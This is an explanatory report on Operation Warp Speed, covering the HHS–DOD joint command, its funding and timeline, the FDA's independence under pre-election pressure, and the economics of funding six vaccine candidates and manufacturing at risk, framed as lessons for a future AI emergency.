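# Operation Warp Speed: a joint emergency command and its lessons for an AI emergency

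## What Operation Warp Speed was and whose powers it had to combine

Operation Warp Speed (OWS) was the United States government's programme to develop, manufacture and distribute COVID-19 vaccines, treatments and tests. President Donald Trump announced it on 15 May 2020. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which houses the main federal medical agencies, ran it jointly with the Department of Defense (DOD). The programme paid several companies to work on vaccines at the same time and bought doses before anyone knew which ones would work. Two vaccines were in use by the end of the year. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) that the United States had never before developed and authorized a vaccine nearly so fast.

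Almost every power the programme used already existed in January 2020. Half a dozen kinds of institution held these powers, and no official below the president could direct even all the federal ones.

### Who held which power in early 2020

Four of the federal agencies belonged to HHS. In *Operation Warp Speed*, their joint testimony to a Senate subcommittee in July 2020, the heads of three of those agencies (Collins, Redfield and Disbrow) explained who did what.

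The National Institutes of Health (NIH) conducted and funded research. Its infectious-disease institute had long collaborated with Moderna, a biotechnology company, and began the first human trial of Moderna's vaccine on 16 March 2020. The Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA) funded the expensive later stages, when a company has a promising product and needs large trials and a factory. It had over 300 industry partnerships and was funding vaccines weeks before OWS was publicly named. HHS announced $456 million for Johnson & Johnson's vaccine on 30 March and up to $483 million for Moderna's on 16 April.

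The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decided whether the resulting products could be used. In a declared emergency it can issue an emergency use authorization (EUA), a temporary permission to use an unlicensed product, if it is reasonable to believe that the product may work and if the known and potential benefits outweigh the risks. Official sources differ on whether the FDA was part of OWS. HHS's *Explaining Operation Warp Speed* (2020), a fact sheet from June, named it as a partner. By December HHS had dropped it from the list, while the Defense Department's page *Operation Warp Speed* still listed it as a contributor. Stephen Hahn, the FDA commissioner, insisted that his agency was an independent regulator, clearly separate from the programme.

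The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) advised on who should receive a vaccine and ran the system for delivering it. In an ordinary year it distributed over 80 million doses to about 40,000 public and private health providers. Its 2016 contract with the distributor McKesson included an option for a pandemic.

DOD had people who could write and manage very large contracts, and logistics on a scale no health agency could match. The Army Materiel Command alone had about 190,000 service members, civilians and contractors.

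The states were responsible for vaccination itself. CDC gave federal money and doses to 64 "awardees" (the 50 states plus some large cities, territories and Pacific island nations), which organized vaccination locally. In June 2020 CDC sent them $140 million from the CARES Act, the main pandemic relief law, to start building up staff before the influenza season.

Moderna's vaccine depended on nearly all of these organizations. NIH scientists developed it with the company. An international funder, the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, paid for the doses in the first trial, which NIH ran. BARDA paid for advanced development. Then the FDA would have to judge the evidence, CDC would have to recommend who should be vaccinated first and ship the vials, and state health departments would have to find staff to give the injections.

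This is a case of fragmented authority, in which the powers needed for one task are split among bodies that cannot give each other orders. The fragmentation was only partial, because NIH, BARDA, the FDA and CDC all answered to the HHS secretary, Alex Azar, who could in principle settle a quarrel between NIH and BARDA. But he had no authority over the Army's contracting officers, and the defence secretary, Mark Esper, had none over BARDA's budget. The FDA had to apply statutory criteria that neither secretary could waive. Federal officials also could not order state health departments to open clinics.

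The administration set up a joint command, a temporary structure in which two or more departments put staff, money and legal powers under one leadership. GAO's *HHS and DOD Transitioned Vaccine Responsibilities to HHS* (2022) traces its formal basis to a June 2020 memorandum of understanding between HHS and DOD. The two secretaries chaired the partnership, with the vaccine executive Moncef Slaoui as chief adviser and General Gustave Perna as chief operating officer. Congress funded the work, but the command existed because the two secretaries had agreed to it, and their agreement had an end date. The command joined only federal departments and did not include the states.

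### Why a vaccine normally takes years

A Department of Defense chart from August 2020, *Operation Warp Speed Accelerated Vaccine Process*, put the typical development time for a vaccine at 73 months, or about six years, and the planned OWS time at 14 months. People often give a higher estimate of about ten years for a new vaccine, but it covers the same steps.

1. **Exploratory and preclinical work.** Researchers choose a target on the virus and test candidate vaccines in cells and animals. For COVID-19 the target was the spike protein, which the virus uses to enter human cells.
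2. **Phase 1 trial.** Usually fewer than 100 healthy volunteers receive the vaccine, mainly to check its safety at rising doses.
3. **Phase 2 trial.** A few dozen to several hundred volunteers take part, and researchers look for evidence of effectiveness and for common short-term side effects.
4. **Phase 3 trial.** Several hundred to several thousand people take part, including people at higher risk of infection. OWS planned for about 30,000 in each trial.
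5. **Review.** The FDA examines the trial data and the manufacturing process before it grants a licence.
6. **Manufacture and distribution.** The company produces the vaccine at full scale and ships it.

The Defense Department put the typical time for trials at 42 months, manufacture at 15, FDA review at 12 and distribution at 6. With 8 months for early research, the stages add up to 83 months, more than the 73-month total, presumably because some of them overlap.

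Two vaccine companies told GAO that they run trial phases in order partly to limit financial risk. Each phase costs a great deal, the later ones most of all, and each gives the company a better idea of whether the next is worth paying for. Companies delay manufacturing for the same reason. Announcing the program in *Remarks on Coronavirus Vaccine Development and an Exchange With Reporters*, Trump (2020) noted that companies typically wait for every regulatory approval before they start production, which can delay a vaccine by a year or more. A good part of the normal delay therefore protects the company's money, and a government willing to lose money can shorten it. This is the idea behind at-risk manufacturing, in which a company produces doses before trials show that the vaccine works.

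HHS said that overlapping the steps "increases the financial risk, but not the product risk", which is mostly right. GAO found that companies combined trial phases or ran them concurrently, and ran some animal studies alongside human trials, but all collected early safety data from a small group before moving to large trials. The FDA also asked for phase 3 evidence before it would authorize a COVID-19 vaccine. But the faster schedule left less time to monitor safety before authorization. The first two authorizations rested on about two months of safety monitoring after the second dose, with longer follow-up still to come.

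The comparison of 73 months with 14 also slightly overstates the time OWS saved. The Defense Department included savings from using vaccine technologies that scientists had developed for other diseases, and from designing candidates as soon as the virus's genetic sequence was available. Both were under way before OWS existed. According to Trump, NIH scientists began work on 11 January 2020, within hours of the sequence appearing online.

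### A goal that changed its wording

The best-known statement of the goal is 300 million doses, with the first available by January 2021. The goal took some months to reach that form. *The U.S. has a new plan to fast-track a COVID-19 vaccine* (Jacobs and Armstrong, 2020), a press report from 30 April, described a plan to make enough doses for most Americans by the end of the year. At the launch two weeks later, HHS spoke of "substantial quantities" by January 2021, in a release quoted in KFF's *President Trump Discusses U.S. Efforts To Develop COVID-19 Vaccine*. In June HHS set a firm target of 300 million doses delivered by January 2021, and in August the Department of Defense gave the deadline as 1 January. By December, the revised version of HHS's *Explaining Operation Warp Speed* gave a January deadline only for the "initial doses" and no date for the full 300 million.

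The change in wording affects how the programme is judged. OWS met the only deadline in the December wording, but it fell far short of the June wording, which called for all 300 million doses by the same month.

### Dates from January 2020 to December 2021

Sources disagree on when OWS began and ended. Most of the disagreement disappears when the name, the vaccination campaign and the partnership between the two departments are treated separately. GAO is the main source for the emergency declarations and the memoranda.

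| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 31 January 2020 | The HHS secretary declares a public health emergency |
| 13 March 2020 | The president declares a national emergency |
| 16 March 2020 | The first trial of Moderna's vaccine begins |
| 15 May 2020 | Trump announces OWS |
| June 2020 | HHS and DOD found the partnership by memorandum, to run until 31 January 2021 |
| 11 and 18 December 2020 | The FDA authorizes the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine, then Moderna's |
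| 14 January 2021 | HHS and DOD extend the partnership to May |
| 20 January 2021 | The government stops using the name "Operation Warp Speed" |
| February 2021 | Responsibility for the work passes to the White House COVID-19 Response Team |
| April 2021 | HHS and DOD extend the partnership again and rename it the Countermeasures Acceleration Group (CAG) |
| 31 December 2021 | The CAG dissolves and HHS takes over its work |

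The better start date for OWS is 15 May 2020, which the White House, the Defense Department and GAO's 2021 audit all give. GAO's 2022 audit puts the announcement in April, but that is when the press first reported the plan.

On 15 January 2021 Jen Psaki, the incoming White House press secretary, said that the new administration would retire the name Operation Warp Speed and change the structure, KPBS (2021) reported. A team under Jeff Zients was to run vaccination from the White House, while General Perna stayed on, according to KVIA's *Biden administration to retire 'Operation Warp Speed' moniker*. Accounts that date the end of OWS to January or February 2021 refer to this change of name and management. But GAO noted in 2021 that HHS and DOD were still working together under the new name, with the HHS secretary now responsible for overall direction. DOD officials went on leading most of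 the vaccine work until the end of the year, so the joint command lasted about nineteen months.

### How much money

Published figures for the cost range from $10 billion to more than $30 billion, largely because they count different things at different dates.

Operation Warp Speed launched with about $10 billion that Congress had directed to it in emergency spending laws, including more than $6.5 billion for BARDA and $3 billion for NIH research. Congress also provided what HHS called "other flexible funding," which raised the budget to about $18 billion by October 2020. In December, HHS was still quoting the $10 billion figure and mentioning the flexible funding separately.

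GAO's figure of about $13 billion counts obligations as of 31 December 2020. An obligation is a legal commitment to pay, such as a signed contract, and the cash may leave the Treasury much later. The December figure can therefore be lower than the October one without any cut in between. Later totals are larger because the government kept buying doses. Business Recorder's *Congressional watchdog warns US health agency unprepared to take over Covid vaccine*, a press report on GAO's 2022 audit, put the investment in developing, making and purchasing vaccines at more than $30 billion.

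### The headline result

In December 2020 the FDA authorized two vaccines that had each shown about 95 percent efficacy in trials. By 31 January 2021 the companies had released 63.7 million doses, about a fifth of OWS's production goal of 300 million, and GAO concluded that OWS had not yet met that goal. The supply came some months late, and by September 2021 the government had acquired over 673 million doses, more than enough to vaccinate the whole population.

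## The joint command of the health and defence departments

Two HHS officials wrote the proposal that became the joint command. Robert Kadlec, a physician who had spent 26 years in the Air Force, was assistant secretary for preparedness and response, and his office included BARDA. Peter Marks directed the FDA centre that reviews vaccines. On 12 April 2020 they sent Alex Azar, the HHS secretary, a memo headed "Project Warp Speed". They wanted enough vaccine for every American who needed it, with broad public access by October 2020. They proposed a team, modelled on the Manhattan Project, that "brings the numerous in-flight efforts under a single authority".

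By that date NIH and BARDA were already backing vaccines separately, and nobody below Azar was in charge of both. Kadlec chose the October deadline, about three months earlier than the one HHS announced in May.

### What the command took from the Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project built the first atomic bomb during the Second World War, with General Leslie Groves running operations and the physicist Robert Oppenheimer running research. *Can Operation Warp Speed Serve as a Model for Accelerating Innovations* reports a July 2024 interview in which Kadlec confirmed that he had copied the project for OWS. The paper identifies two similarities, the pairing of a scientist with a general and the use of parallel bets. Groves and Oppenheimer pursued three ways of enriching uranium and built large plants for each before they had finished testing the methods, and OWS bet on its vaccines in the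 same way.

The planners also dropped the idea of federal control from end to end, which some of them had thought a Manhattan Project for vaccines implied. Adam Boehler, who then headed a federal development finance agency and joined the programme's board, described the change in *A founding member of Operation Warp Speed's advice to the Biden administration* (Washington Examiner, 2021). The group soon concluded that the large drug companies would produce a vaccine faster than any federal agency could. The companies therefore kept their own scientists and factories, and the "single authority" in the memo came to mean authority over the government's share of the work.

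About ten days after the memo, Kadlec also moved the head of BARDA, Rick Bright, to a lower post at NIH. In May, Bright filed a whistleblower complaint alleging that Kadlec had punished him for insisting on scientifically vetted products and resisting hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that the administration was promoting against COVID-19. HHS denied retaliation. The Office of Special Counsel, which protects federal whistleblowers, found a substantial likelihood of wrongdoing and recommended that HHS reinstate Bright. The dispute concerned treatments more than vaccines, but because of his removal, BARDA, the programme's main funding office, entered OWS under new leadership.

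### How Azar brought in the Defense Department

Azar described these weeks in an interview with the policy newsletter Statecraft. He said that he and Kadlec began thinking about a new kind of programme after BARDA granted half a billion dollars to a drug company. He did not name the company, but the awards to Johnson & Johnson and Moderna were about that size. He complained that a grant does not bind the company on price, quantity or delivery date, and he wanted the government to act as a buyer with a schedule.

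HHS was poorly equipped for the logistics, operations and procurement involved. Azar said these were not his department's core work, while DOD did all of them every day. So one weekend he called Mark Esper, the defence secretary, on his cell phone. By Azar's account, Esper answered at once: "Whatever you need, you have the entire Department of Defense at your disposal." When DOD joined, Kadlec changed the name from "Project Warp Speed" to "Operation Warp Speed".

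Azar thought this call was decisive, and he acknowledged how much luck it involved. HHS secretaries rank low in the cabinet (he called his post "JV", or junior varsity), and he doubted that an earlier defence secretary such as Donald Rumsfeld would have made the same offer. Azar and Esper were also friends. Azar concluded that the government cannot design lasting systems on the assumption that such people will be in office, and that it needs a written playbook for merging DOD with HHS or another department. This is one participant's recollection, some three years later, of a success he shared in. His emphasis on the friendship is easier to believe, however, because it does not flatter his own design.

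The dates support him. The departments' memorandum came at least two weeks after Trump's announcement, and until then the joint command relied on the word of two secretaries.

### The chain of command, and one shortage that passed through it

Azar and Esper chaired the board at the top of the operation. The only other publicly named members were Jared Kushner, the president's son-in-law and senior adviser, and Boehler. Four health officials advised the board but had no vote: Francis Collins, who ran the government's medical research agency, NIH; Robert Redfield, who ran its vaccination system at CDC; Anthony Fauci, who headed NIH's infectious-disease institute; and Deborah Birx, the White House coronavirus coordinator.

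Two leaders ranked below the board: Moncef Slaoui, the chief adviser, and General Gustave Perna, the chief operating officer. Slaoui had run research and then vaccines at the drug company GlaxoSmithKline, and his continuing financial ties to industry became controversial. Boehler recalled that the team interviewed four candidates for Slaoui's post and hired the only one who did not say that a safe and highly effective vaccine within a year was impossible. Perna came from the Army Materiel Command. Slaoui advised on the science and on manufacturing, and Perna handled supply, production and delivery. GAO's *COVID-19* (2022), an audit of the programme's handover to HHS, classed both men's jobs as HHS posts, although Perna was a serving general. The chief of staff was a DOD post.

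The next layer was a senior leadership team. According to GAO's *COVID-19* (2020), an audit from that November, it consisted of Slaoui, Perna, the directors of five areas of work and the HHS deputy chief of staff for policy. The five areas were vaccines; therapeutics; diagnostics; security; and supply, production and distribution. Matthew Hepburn directed vaccines. Paul Ostrowski, a retired lieutenant general who had directed the Army Acquisition Corps, directed supply, production and distribution.

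The command had few people of its own. GAO counted 76 officials on assignment from the Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps in September 2021. HHS mostly did not assign a fixed number of staff. It said that hundreds of people at CDC, NIH and other agencies worked on the programme, presumably most of them from their existing posts.

Material shortages show most clearly how the joint command turned a problem into an order. Representatives of one vaccine plant told GAO that they were waiting 4 to 12 weeks for items that were usually available within a week before the pandemic. Ostrowski was responsible for such problems. HHS and DOD had drawn up a list of critical supplies that all six of the programme's vaccines needed, so officials could see when companies were competing for the same item. The supply-chain staff could then recommend a priority rating, which requires a supplier to fill the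 rated order before unrated ones.

The Defense Production Act of 1950 gives the power to issue these priority ratings to the president, who has delegated it to particular departments. The command therefore had to pass the matter to an HHS or DOD office with that power, and the supplier did not have to move the order up its queue until that office had rated the contract. By December 2020, the two departments had rated 18 supply contracts for vaccine companies.

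If the structure worked as officials described it to GAO, the leadership team made recommendations on larger choices, such as which vaccines to support, and the board decided. Although the vaccines were publicly known as "Operation Warp Speed" vaccines, the departments' ordinary contracting offices signed the contracts, not OWS itself. BARDA made some of the awards, and the Army Contracting Command made others on behalf of the Defense Department's office for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear defence.

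### A command without a statute

Congress passed no law to create the joint command, and the departments did not need one because each already held the powers it contributed.

| What the programme used | Who held it | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Money for vaccines and treatments | HHS | Two emergency spending laws of March 2020 |
| Emergency use authorization | HHS secretary, who delegated it to the FDA commissioner | Food and drug law, once the secretary declares that an emergency justifies it |
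| Contracts outside normal procurement rules | HHS and DOD | Existing contracting statutes |
| Priority ratings | HHS and DOD | Defense Production Act, by delegation |
| Contracting officers, logistics staff, engineers | DOD | Its ordinary budget and organization |

The June 2020 memorandum set the two departments' powers side by side and named five areas of work. A memorandum between departments cannot give an official a power that Congress gave to someone else, so every formal act still needed an officer of the department that held the power. When the departments renewed the agreement in April 2021, they spelled out the division of labour. The defence department was to name the directors of three of the five areas. By then, contracting had replaced diagnostics as one of the five.

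Avoiding Congress was partly deliberate. Azar told Statecraft that the programme would not have happened if it had needed a new appropriation. He thought the White House budget office would have refused to send the request, because a must-pass bill for $26 billion would have grown to half a trillion with unrelated spending. Congress had already approved about $2 trillion for pandemic relief, and he told his planners to stop worrying about money. He kept the senior Democrat and Republican on the House and Senate appropriations committees informed and recalled no trouble from either party.

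Setting up the command without a founding statute was quick, but a statute could have specified who could overrule whom and required the programme to report on particular decisions. Instead, Congress had Azar's willingness to keep four legislators informed and a clause in the CARES Act that required GAO to monitor the whole federal response. Much of the public record of how the command worked exists because of that clause.

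### How much Slaoui and Perna could decide alone

D'Souza and colleagues claim that the two leaders "did not need permission for most of the decisions required to run OWS". They add that the pair, like Groves and Oppenheimer, had emergency authorities and an unrestricted budget. If that is right, the joint command was close to the single authority that Kadlec and Marks had asked for.

Azar similarly recalled that he had to find the right people and then "isolate them", so that Perna and Slaoui could work without political or bureaucratic interference. He also described the money available as effectively unlimited.

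Officials told GAO in 2020 that the leadership team provided "information, advice, and recommendations", which the board used to make decisions. They also said the board gave guidance and received updates on progress, which sounds more like supervision than daily control. The leadership team included Paul Mango, the deputy chief of staff for policy, who had planned the programme with HHS secretary Azar and others, so Azar had someone close to him working alongside Slaoui and Perna.

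Both kinds of evidence have weaknesses. D'Souza and colleagues relied on journalists' accounts and on the interview with Kadlec, who had designed the programme and so had an incentive to believe the design worked. GAO described the formal structure. A formal structure usually shows more control from above than people experience in practice.

Much of the disagreement is over the word "most". Most decisions in such a programme are small, such as which plant needs an extra engineer, which shipment to chase, or which two teams should talk to each other. Slaoui and Perna plausibly settled these themselves and saved weeks by doing so. The smaller number of decisions that committed the government needed other people. Contracting officers had to sign the awards, an office with delegated power had to rate an order, and the FDA had to judge the vaccine. Two cabinet secretaries had also given the two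 leaders their freedom and could have taken it back. The phrase "no permission" is therefore less accurate than saying that the people whose permission they needed, except the FDA, had agreed in advance to give it quickly.

### What the command did not absorb

Much of the federal government, like the states and the companies, remained outside the joint command. DOD ran its own COVID-19 research on vaccines, treatments and tests for service members separately from OWS. The Department of Veterans Affairs was a partner but did not join the command. By September 2020, 19 of its facilities were running trials for three of the programme's vaccines.

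The FDA's separation from the programme mattered most, but it was untidy from the start because Marks had helped to design the programme and then left it. In June, members of the House Energy and Commerce Committee asked the FDA commissioner, Stephen Hahn, about reports that Marks had left because he feared political pressure. FDAnews' *Hahn Vows Regulatory Independence From Operation Warp Speed* reports that Hahn answered that the agency would judge vaccines strictly on science and data. He said he had drawn "a very bright line" between the FDA and the programme. His staff would give technical help, he said, and the manufacturers would decide whether to go forward.

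According to Citeline's *Hahn Pledges FDA Independence While Maintaining Role On Warp Speed*, Hahn planned to take part in the programme's discussions but not in its specific decisions, a looser separation than other FDA officials had described. Janet Woodcock took temporary leave as director of the FDA's drug centre to work on OWS. The separation therefore applied to decisions, but people and advice still moved between the FDA and OWS.

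The legal separation between OWS and the FDA was weaker than Hahn's phrase suggests. Congress gave the HHS secretary the power to authorize products in an emergency, and the FDA commissioner exercises it by delegation. Hahn's authority to refuse an OWS vaccine therefore came from Azar, the secretary, who also chaired the OWS board. The statutory criteria bound both men, but they set a lower bar for effectiveness than a full licence does. In general guidance from 2017, the FDA had set no minimum number or type of studies and had promised to judge case by case. The agency could therefore largely decide how much evidence a COVID-19 vaccine would need, with a presidential election approaching on 3 November.

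### The pressure on the FDA before the election

Trump repeatedly said that the FDA could authorize a vaccine before election day, and he accused its staff of belonging to "the deep state". Paul Offit, a vaccine expert on the panel that advises the agency, told Good Morning America he feared that the administration "would just dip their hand into Operation Warp Speed" because of the election. His fear was reasonable because the programme was making doses before trials had finished, so there would be doses to hand out by autumn whether or not the evidence was ready.

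Hahn went into September in a weak position. At a news conference in late August, he had embarrassed the agency by overstating the benefit of treating patients with blood plasma from people who had recovered.

The companies were the first to resist publicly. On 8 September the heads of nine drug firms, organized by Albert Bourla of Pfizer, published a pledge in 14 newspapers to submit a vaccine for approval only "after demonstrating safety and efficacy". The pledge had practical force because the FDA authorizes a vaccine when its developer applies, and the signatories included the developers of all six OWS vaccines. They made the pledge even though their companies had taken, or hoped to take, billions of federal dollars. They also had a commercial motive, because a vaccine that the public saw as an election stunt would have damaged every firm that sold one.

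Two days later, eight senior FDA career officials, including Marks and Woodcock, defended the agency's standards in *USA Today*. In FDAnews' *Hahn Stresses He Won't Overrule Career Scientists*, Hahn promised that the agency would "call the balls and strikes" on the data and not cut corners.

The dispute then moved to guidance the FDA had drafted on the evidence it expected from companies before it would authorize a COVID-19 vaccine. Trump said that he might block it. *Experts call on Hahn to shield FDA from political influence* (Mezher 2020) reported that days later, more than 30 experts in regulation and medicine sent Hahn an open letter urging him to protect the agency. The White House refused to approve the guidance. A *New York Times* article from autumn 2020, later included in the record of a House hearing (Kaplan, LaFraniere and colleagues 2024), cited two senior administration officials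 on the pressure on Hahn. The president, Kushner and Mark Meadows, the White House chief of staff, had each telephoned him directly to urge him to move faster on vaccines and treatments.

Kushner's call matters for the design of the command because he sat on the board of the programme whose products the FDA was about to judge. Hahn could keep his reviewers away from the programme's decisions, but he could do little to stop a member of its board from calling him.

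In October the FDA published the guidelines anyway. The important one was that the FDA wanted at least half the volunteers in the large trial to have two months of safety follow-up after their last dose before it would consider an application. AP's *Former FDA Chief Wants More Independent Agency* called the publication open defiance of the White House and said the rules effectively ended Trump's hopes for his vaccine timetable.

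That settled the matter because of the trials' timing. Pfizer and Moderna began their large trials on 27 July. Pfizer gave its two doses three weeks apart, so its first volunteers had their second injection in mid-August and reached the two-month mark in mid-October. Most volunteers enrolled later, so half of them could not reach the mark before 3 November, however fast anyone worked.

The rule caused a delay during an epidemic that had killed about 224,000 Americans by GAO's November count, but the delay appears to have been short. Pfizer announced its first efficacy results on 9 November and applied to the FDA on 20 November, so it waited at most eleven days for safety data after the efficacy result.

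The separation held for vaccines, but the structure of the command does not explain why. Hahn published guidance that his superiors opposed, career officials backed him in print, and the companies had already bound themselves. A more compliant commissioner would have had the same legal position and the same secretary above him. The record on treatments was weaker. GAO found that the FDA had not always made public the evidence behind its emergency authorizations for them. After he left office, Hahn argued in FDAnews' *Stephen Hahn Calls for Independent FDA to Protect Against Political Interference* that the FDA would be stronger as an independent agency outside HHS.

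## Paying for vaccines before anyone knew they worked

The FDA authorized the first vaccine on 11 December 2020, and the first Americans received it three days later. Factories had made those doses while the trials were still running. Operation Warp Speed had accepted much of the financial risk of this early manufacturing for most of its vaccine candidates.

### Six candidates on three technologies

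In August 2020 Moncef Slaoui and Matthew Hepburn, who directed the programme's vaccine work, explained in the *New England Journal of Medicine* how they had chosen what to fund. According to GAO's summary of their criteria, a candidate needed good data from animals or early human trials. It had to be able to enter a large trial between July and November 2020 and give results by mid-2021, and its technology had to allow reliable production of more than 100 million doses by then.

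The programme backed two candidates on each of three platforms, which are general methods of making vaccines that scientists can adapt to new viruses. Moderna, and Pfizer with its German partner BioNTech, used messenger RNA (mRNA), a molecule that carries instructions for human cells to make the spike protein. Johnson & Johnson and AstraZeneca put the instructions inside an adenovirus, a type of virus that can cause colds, altered so that it could not reproduce. Novavax, and Sanofi with GSK, made the spike protein itself and added an adjuvant, an ingredient that strengthens the immune response. Hepatitis B vaccines already used the protein method, but no licensed vaccine had used either of the other two.

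The planners also considered a fourth platform, a virus that can still reproduce in the body. The economist Bown (2022) reports in *Covid-19 vaccine supply chains and the Defense Production Act* that Merck and the nonprofit IAVI received $38 million in April 2020 for a candidate based on a licensed Ebola vaccine. They dropped it after a disappointing first trial.

Most Americans received mRNA vaccines, but in early 2020 some scientists doubted that the technology would ever be practical. D'Souza and colleagues argue that public money can achieve more by supporting a neglected long shot, because companies tend to crowd into the technologies that look most promising. They acknowledge that some technologies have too little promise to be worth funding.

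### The odds of at least one success

The chance that at least one of the six vaccines would succeed mattered most, since the programme did not need all of them to work. If each candidate succeeds with chance p, independently of the others, then all six fail with chance (1 − p)^6 and at least one succeeds with chance 1 − (1 − p)^6.

If each of the six candidates independently has a 7 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.93^6, or about 35 percent. If each has a 30 percent chance, it is 1 − 0.7^6, or about 88 percent. The lower value is close to a historical rate cited by D'Souza and colleagues: fewer than 7 percent of vaccine candidates with sponsors outside industry get from development to a licence. The higher value suits OWS better, because companies sponsored all six candidates and the selection criteria excluded those with weak early data. Ahuja and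 colleagues, economists who modelled the COVID-19 candidates, gave the best-placed ones a 28.8 percent chance each.

The government could have saved money by funding the candidates one at a time and stopping at the first success. At p = 0.3, it would have paid for about three candidates on average instead of six. But if each took a year, the search would have lasted about three years on average.

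The formula overstates the odds because the candidates could fail for the same reasons. All six aimed at the spike protein, so all six would have failed if that had been the wrong target. The two candidates on each platform also shared the risk that the platform would not suit this virus.

As an invented example, suppose there is an 80 percent chance that the spike protein is a workable target, a 75 percent chance that any given platform suits it, and a 50 percent chance that each candidate succeeds if both conditions hold. Each candidate's overall chance of success is then 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.3, as before.

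If the target works, a platform with two candidates has a 0.75 × (1 − 0.5²), or about 56 percent, chance of producing a success. The chance that at least one of three such platforms succeeds is about 92 percent. Multiplying by the 80 percent chance that the target works gives 73 percent overall, not 88. If all six candidates shared one platform, the overall chance would be 59 percent. Adding more candidates could never raise the overall chance above 80 percent.

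The model by Ahuja and colleagues has the same structure and gave a similar result for a portfolio of four candidates. The four with the best individual chances would have a 74.3 percent chance of at least one success if their outcomes were independent, but three of them used the same platform, and the modelled chance was 63.1 percent. Replacing one of those three with an mRNA candidate raised it to 65.8 percent, even though the mRNA candidate had only a 21.6 percent chance of success on its own.

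Some economists thought six candidates were too few. In 2020, Athey and colleagues called for spending $70 billion on 15 to 20. In their later estimates, the twentieth candidate added only 0.2 percentage points to the chance of at least one success. At $70 billion for 20 candidates, each costs $3.5 billion, so the twentieth pays for itself only if having a vaccine is worth more than about $1.75 trillion. That was plausible in 2020, when one forecast put total American losses from the pandemic at $16 trillion. But the result depends heavily on the 0.2-point estimate, which is uncertain.

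Four of the six candidates eventually won authorization in the United States. If each had an independent 30 percent chance, four or more would succeed only about 7 percent of the time. Either the odds were better than the model implied, or the candidates' chances were linked in a way that helped the programme, since they all targeted the spike protein and it proved a good target.

### Paying for effort and paying for results

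Economists call payments towards a company's costs "push" funding and payments for a successful product "pull" funding. OWS used both. Its pull funding took the form of advance purchase agreements, contracts to buy a set number of doses if the FDA authorized the vaccine.

Once a company has built a vaccine factory, a government buyer can bargain the price down to little more than the cost of making each dose. Companies that foresee this invest too little. According to Bown, a purchase agreement that legally commits the government to buy in advance can reassure them. He also found that the United States had apparently honoured its 2020 contracts with companies whose vaccines were still unauthorized at the end of 2021. By contrast, when the influenza pandemic of 2009–10 faded, some governments had withdrawn funding and companies had lost money.

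Pull funding is expensive when some of the candidates are long shots, as an example from D'Souza and colleagues shows. Two companies must each invest $1 billion. One has a 50 percent chance of success and the other 10 percent. The first company breaks even if success pays $2 billion, but the second needs $10 billion. A government that offers both the same prize must therefore offer $10 billion to attract both, and it would pay $6 billion on average. It could instead cover both companies' costs for $2 billion.

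Under push funding, a company gets paid whether or not it succeeds, so it may inflate its bills or spend the money on a pet project. Ahuja and colleagues therefore recommended covering about 85 percent of costs in advance and leaving the company to earn the rest through sales.

GAO found in an April 2021 audit that five of the six companies received money for some development work, while Pfizer accepted only a purchase order. The Congressional Research Service's *Operation Warp Speed Contracts for COVID-19 Vaccines and Ancillary Vaccination Materials* also lists Novavax as purchase-only, but Novavax received $60 million in June 2020 to make components for its trials. The development money also gave the government information about production. Officials told GAO that the five companies let government staff into their factories, where they could see problems firsthand.

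By November 2020 the government had ordered an initial 600 million doses, 100 million from each of six companies. GAO estimated the value of these awards, including the development work, at $12.8 billion. The first orders alone would have met the goal of 300 million doses if any three of the six vaccines had succeeded. The government also had options to buy more doses in case fewer succeeded.

Sources disagree about how much of this money the government would have lost on a failed vaccine. *How To Reuse the Operation Warp Speed Model* (2023), from the think tank Institute for Progress, claims that every contract except Pfizer's committed the government to buy doses even without FDA authorization. GAO found payment and termination terms meant to limit the government's liability in that case. GAO's finding is more reliable because it is based on the award documents. The government risked what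 it had paid for trials, factories and early production, but probably not the full price of every dose.

### What the trials overlapped and what they kept

GAO examined the trials by comparing each vaccine candidate's progress with a nine-level scale that HHS uses to track medical products, from basic research to monitoring after a licence. It sent the six companies a questionnaire based on the scale, checked their answers against documents where it could, and interviewed the companies.

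- **Trial phases.** All five companies that had begun phase 3 by January 2021 did so before they had finished phase 1. One company said that it would normally spend six months reviewing phase 2 data before starting phase 3. This time it took three weeks.
- **Animal studies.** At least half of the companies began human trials before completing certain animal studies of safety and efficacy. They ran these studies alongside the trials or relied on data from earlier vaccines on the same platform. One company had more than ten earlier toxicology studies and judged new ones unnecessary.
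- **Choice of dose.** One company did not take the time to find the lowest effective dose. It chose a dose that people tolerated and that had the best chance of working, and accepted that it might be higher than necessary.

Choosing a high dose made success more likely but could leave fewer doses. D'Souza and colleagues cite simulations in which giving smaller doses to more people would have saved lives while supplies were short.

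The companies kept the steps that protected volunteers and tested whether their vaccines worked. All six measured immune responses in animals and exposed vaccinated animals to the virus to see whether they were protected. They also kept the small early safety trials. Pfizer and Moderna had validated their manufacturing processes by the time the FDA authorized their vaccines.

The evidence still had gaps when the vaccines were authorized. The main trials enrolled mostly healthy adults and at first excluded children and pregnant women, which is not unusual. Median follow-up for the first two vaccines was two months, while a full licence typically requires at least six. The trials also could not show how well a single dose worked. Some rare reactions appeared only after public vaccination began. The CDC found 11.1 cases of anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction, per million doses of Pfizer's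 vaccine and 2.5 per million of Moderna's.

GAO's review is good evidence that the companies did not skip whole stages of testing. It is weaker evidence about the details of that testing, because for four of the six candidates GAO relied partly on what the companies told it. GAO also did not assess whether the vaccines met the legal standard for authorization, which was the FDA's job.

### Starting the factories early

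Vaccine production has two main stages, making the active substance in bulk and putting the finished product into sterile vials, which may happen at different plants. Building or converting a plant, finding suppliers and passing inspections can take months or years, so OWS paid companies to do this work during the trials. By January 2021 five of the six companies had started large-scale manufacturing, although only two had an authorized vaccine.

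Ahuja and colleagues estimated that if at-risk manufacturing made the programme's production capacity available three months earlier, it reduced the pandemic's harm to the United States by $390 billion. With about twice the capacity, they estimated, the gain would have been $560 billion. Both figures depend on the assumed three months, which nobody can check directly. Even one month would plausibly have been worth several times the programme's budget, if the gain was roughly proportional to the time saved.

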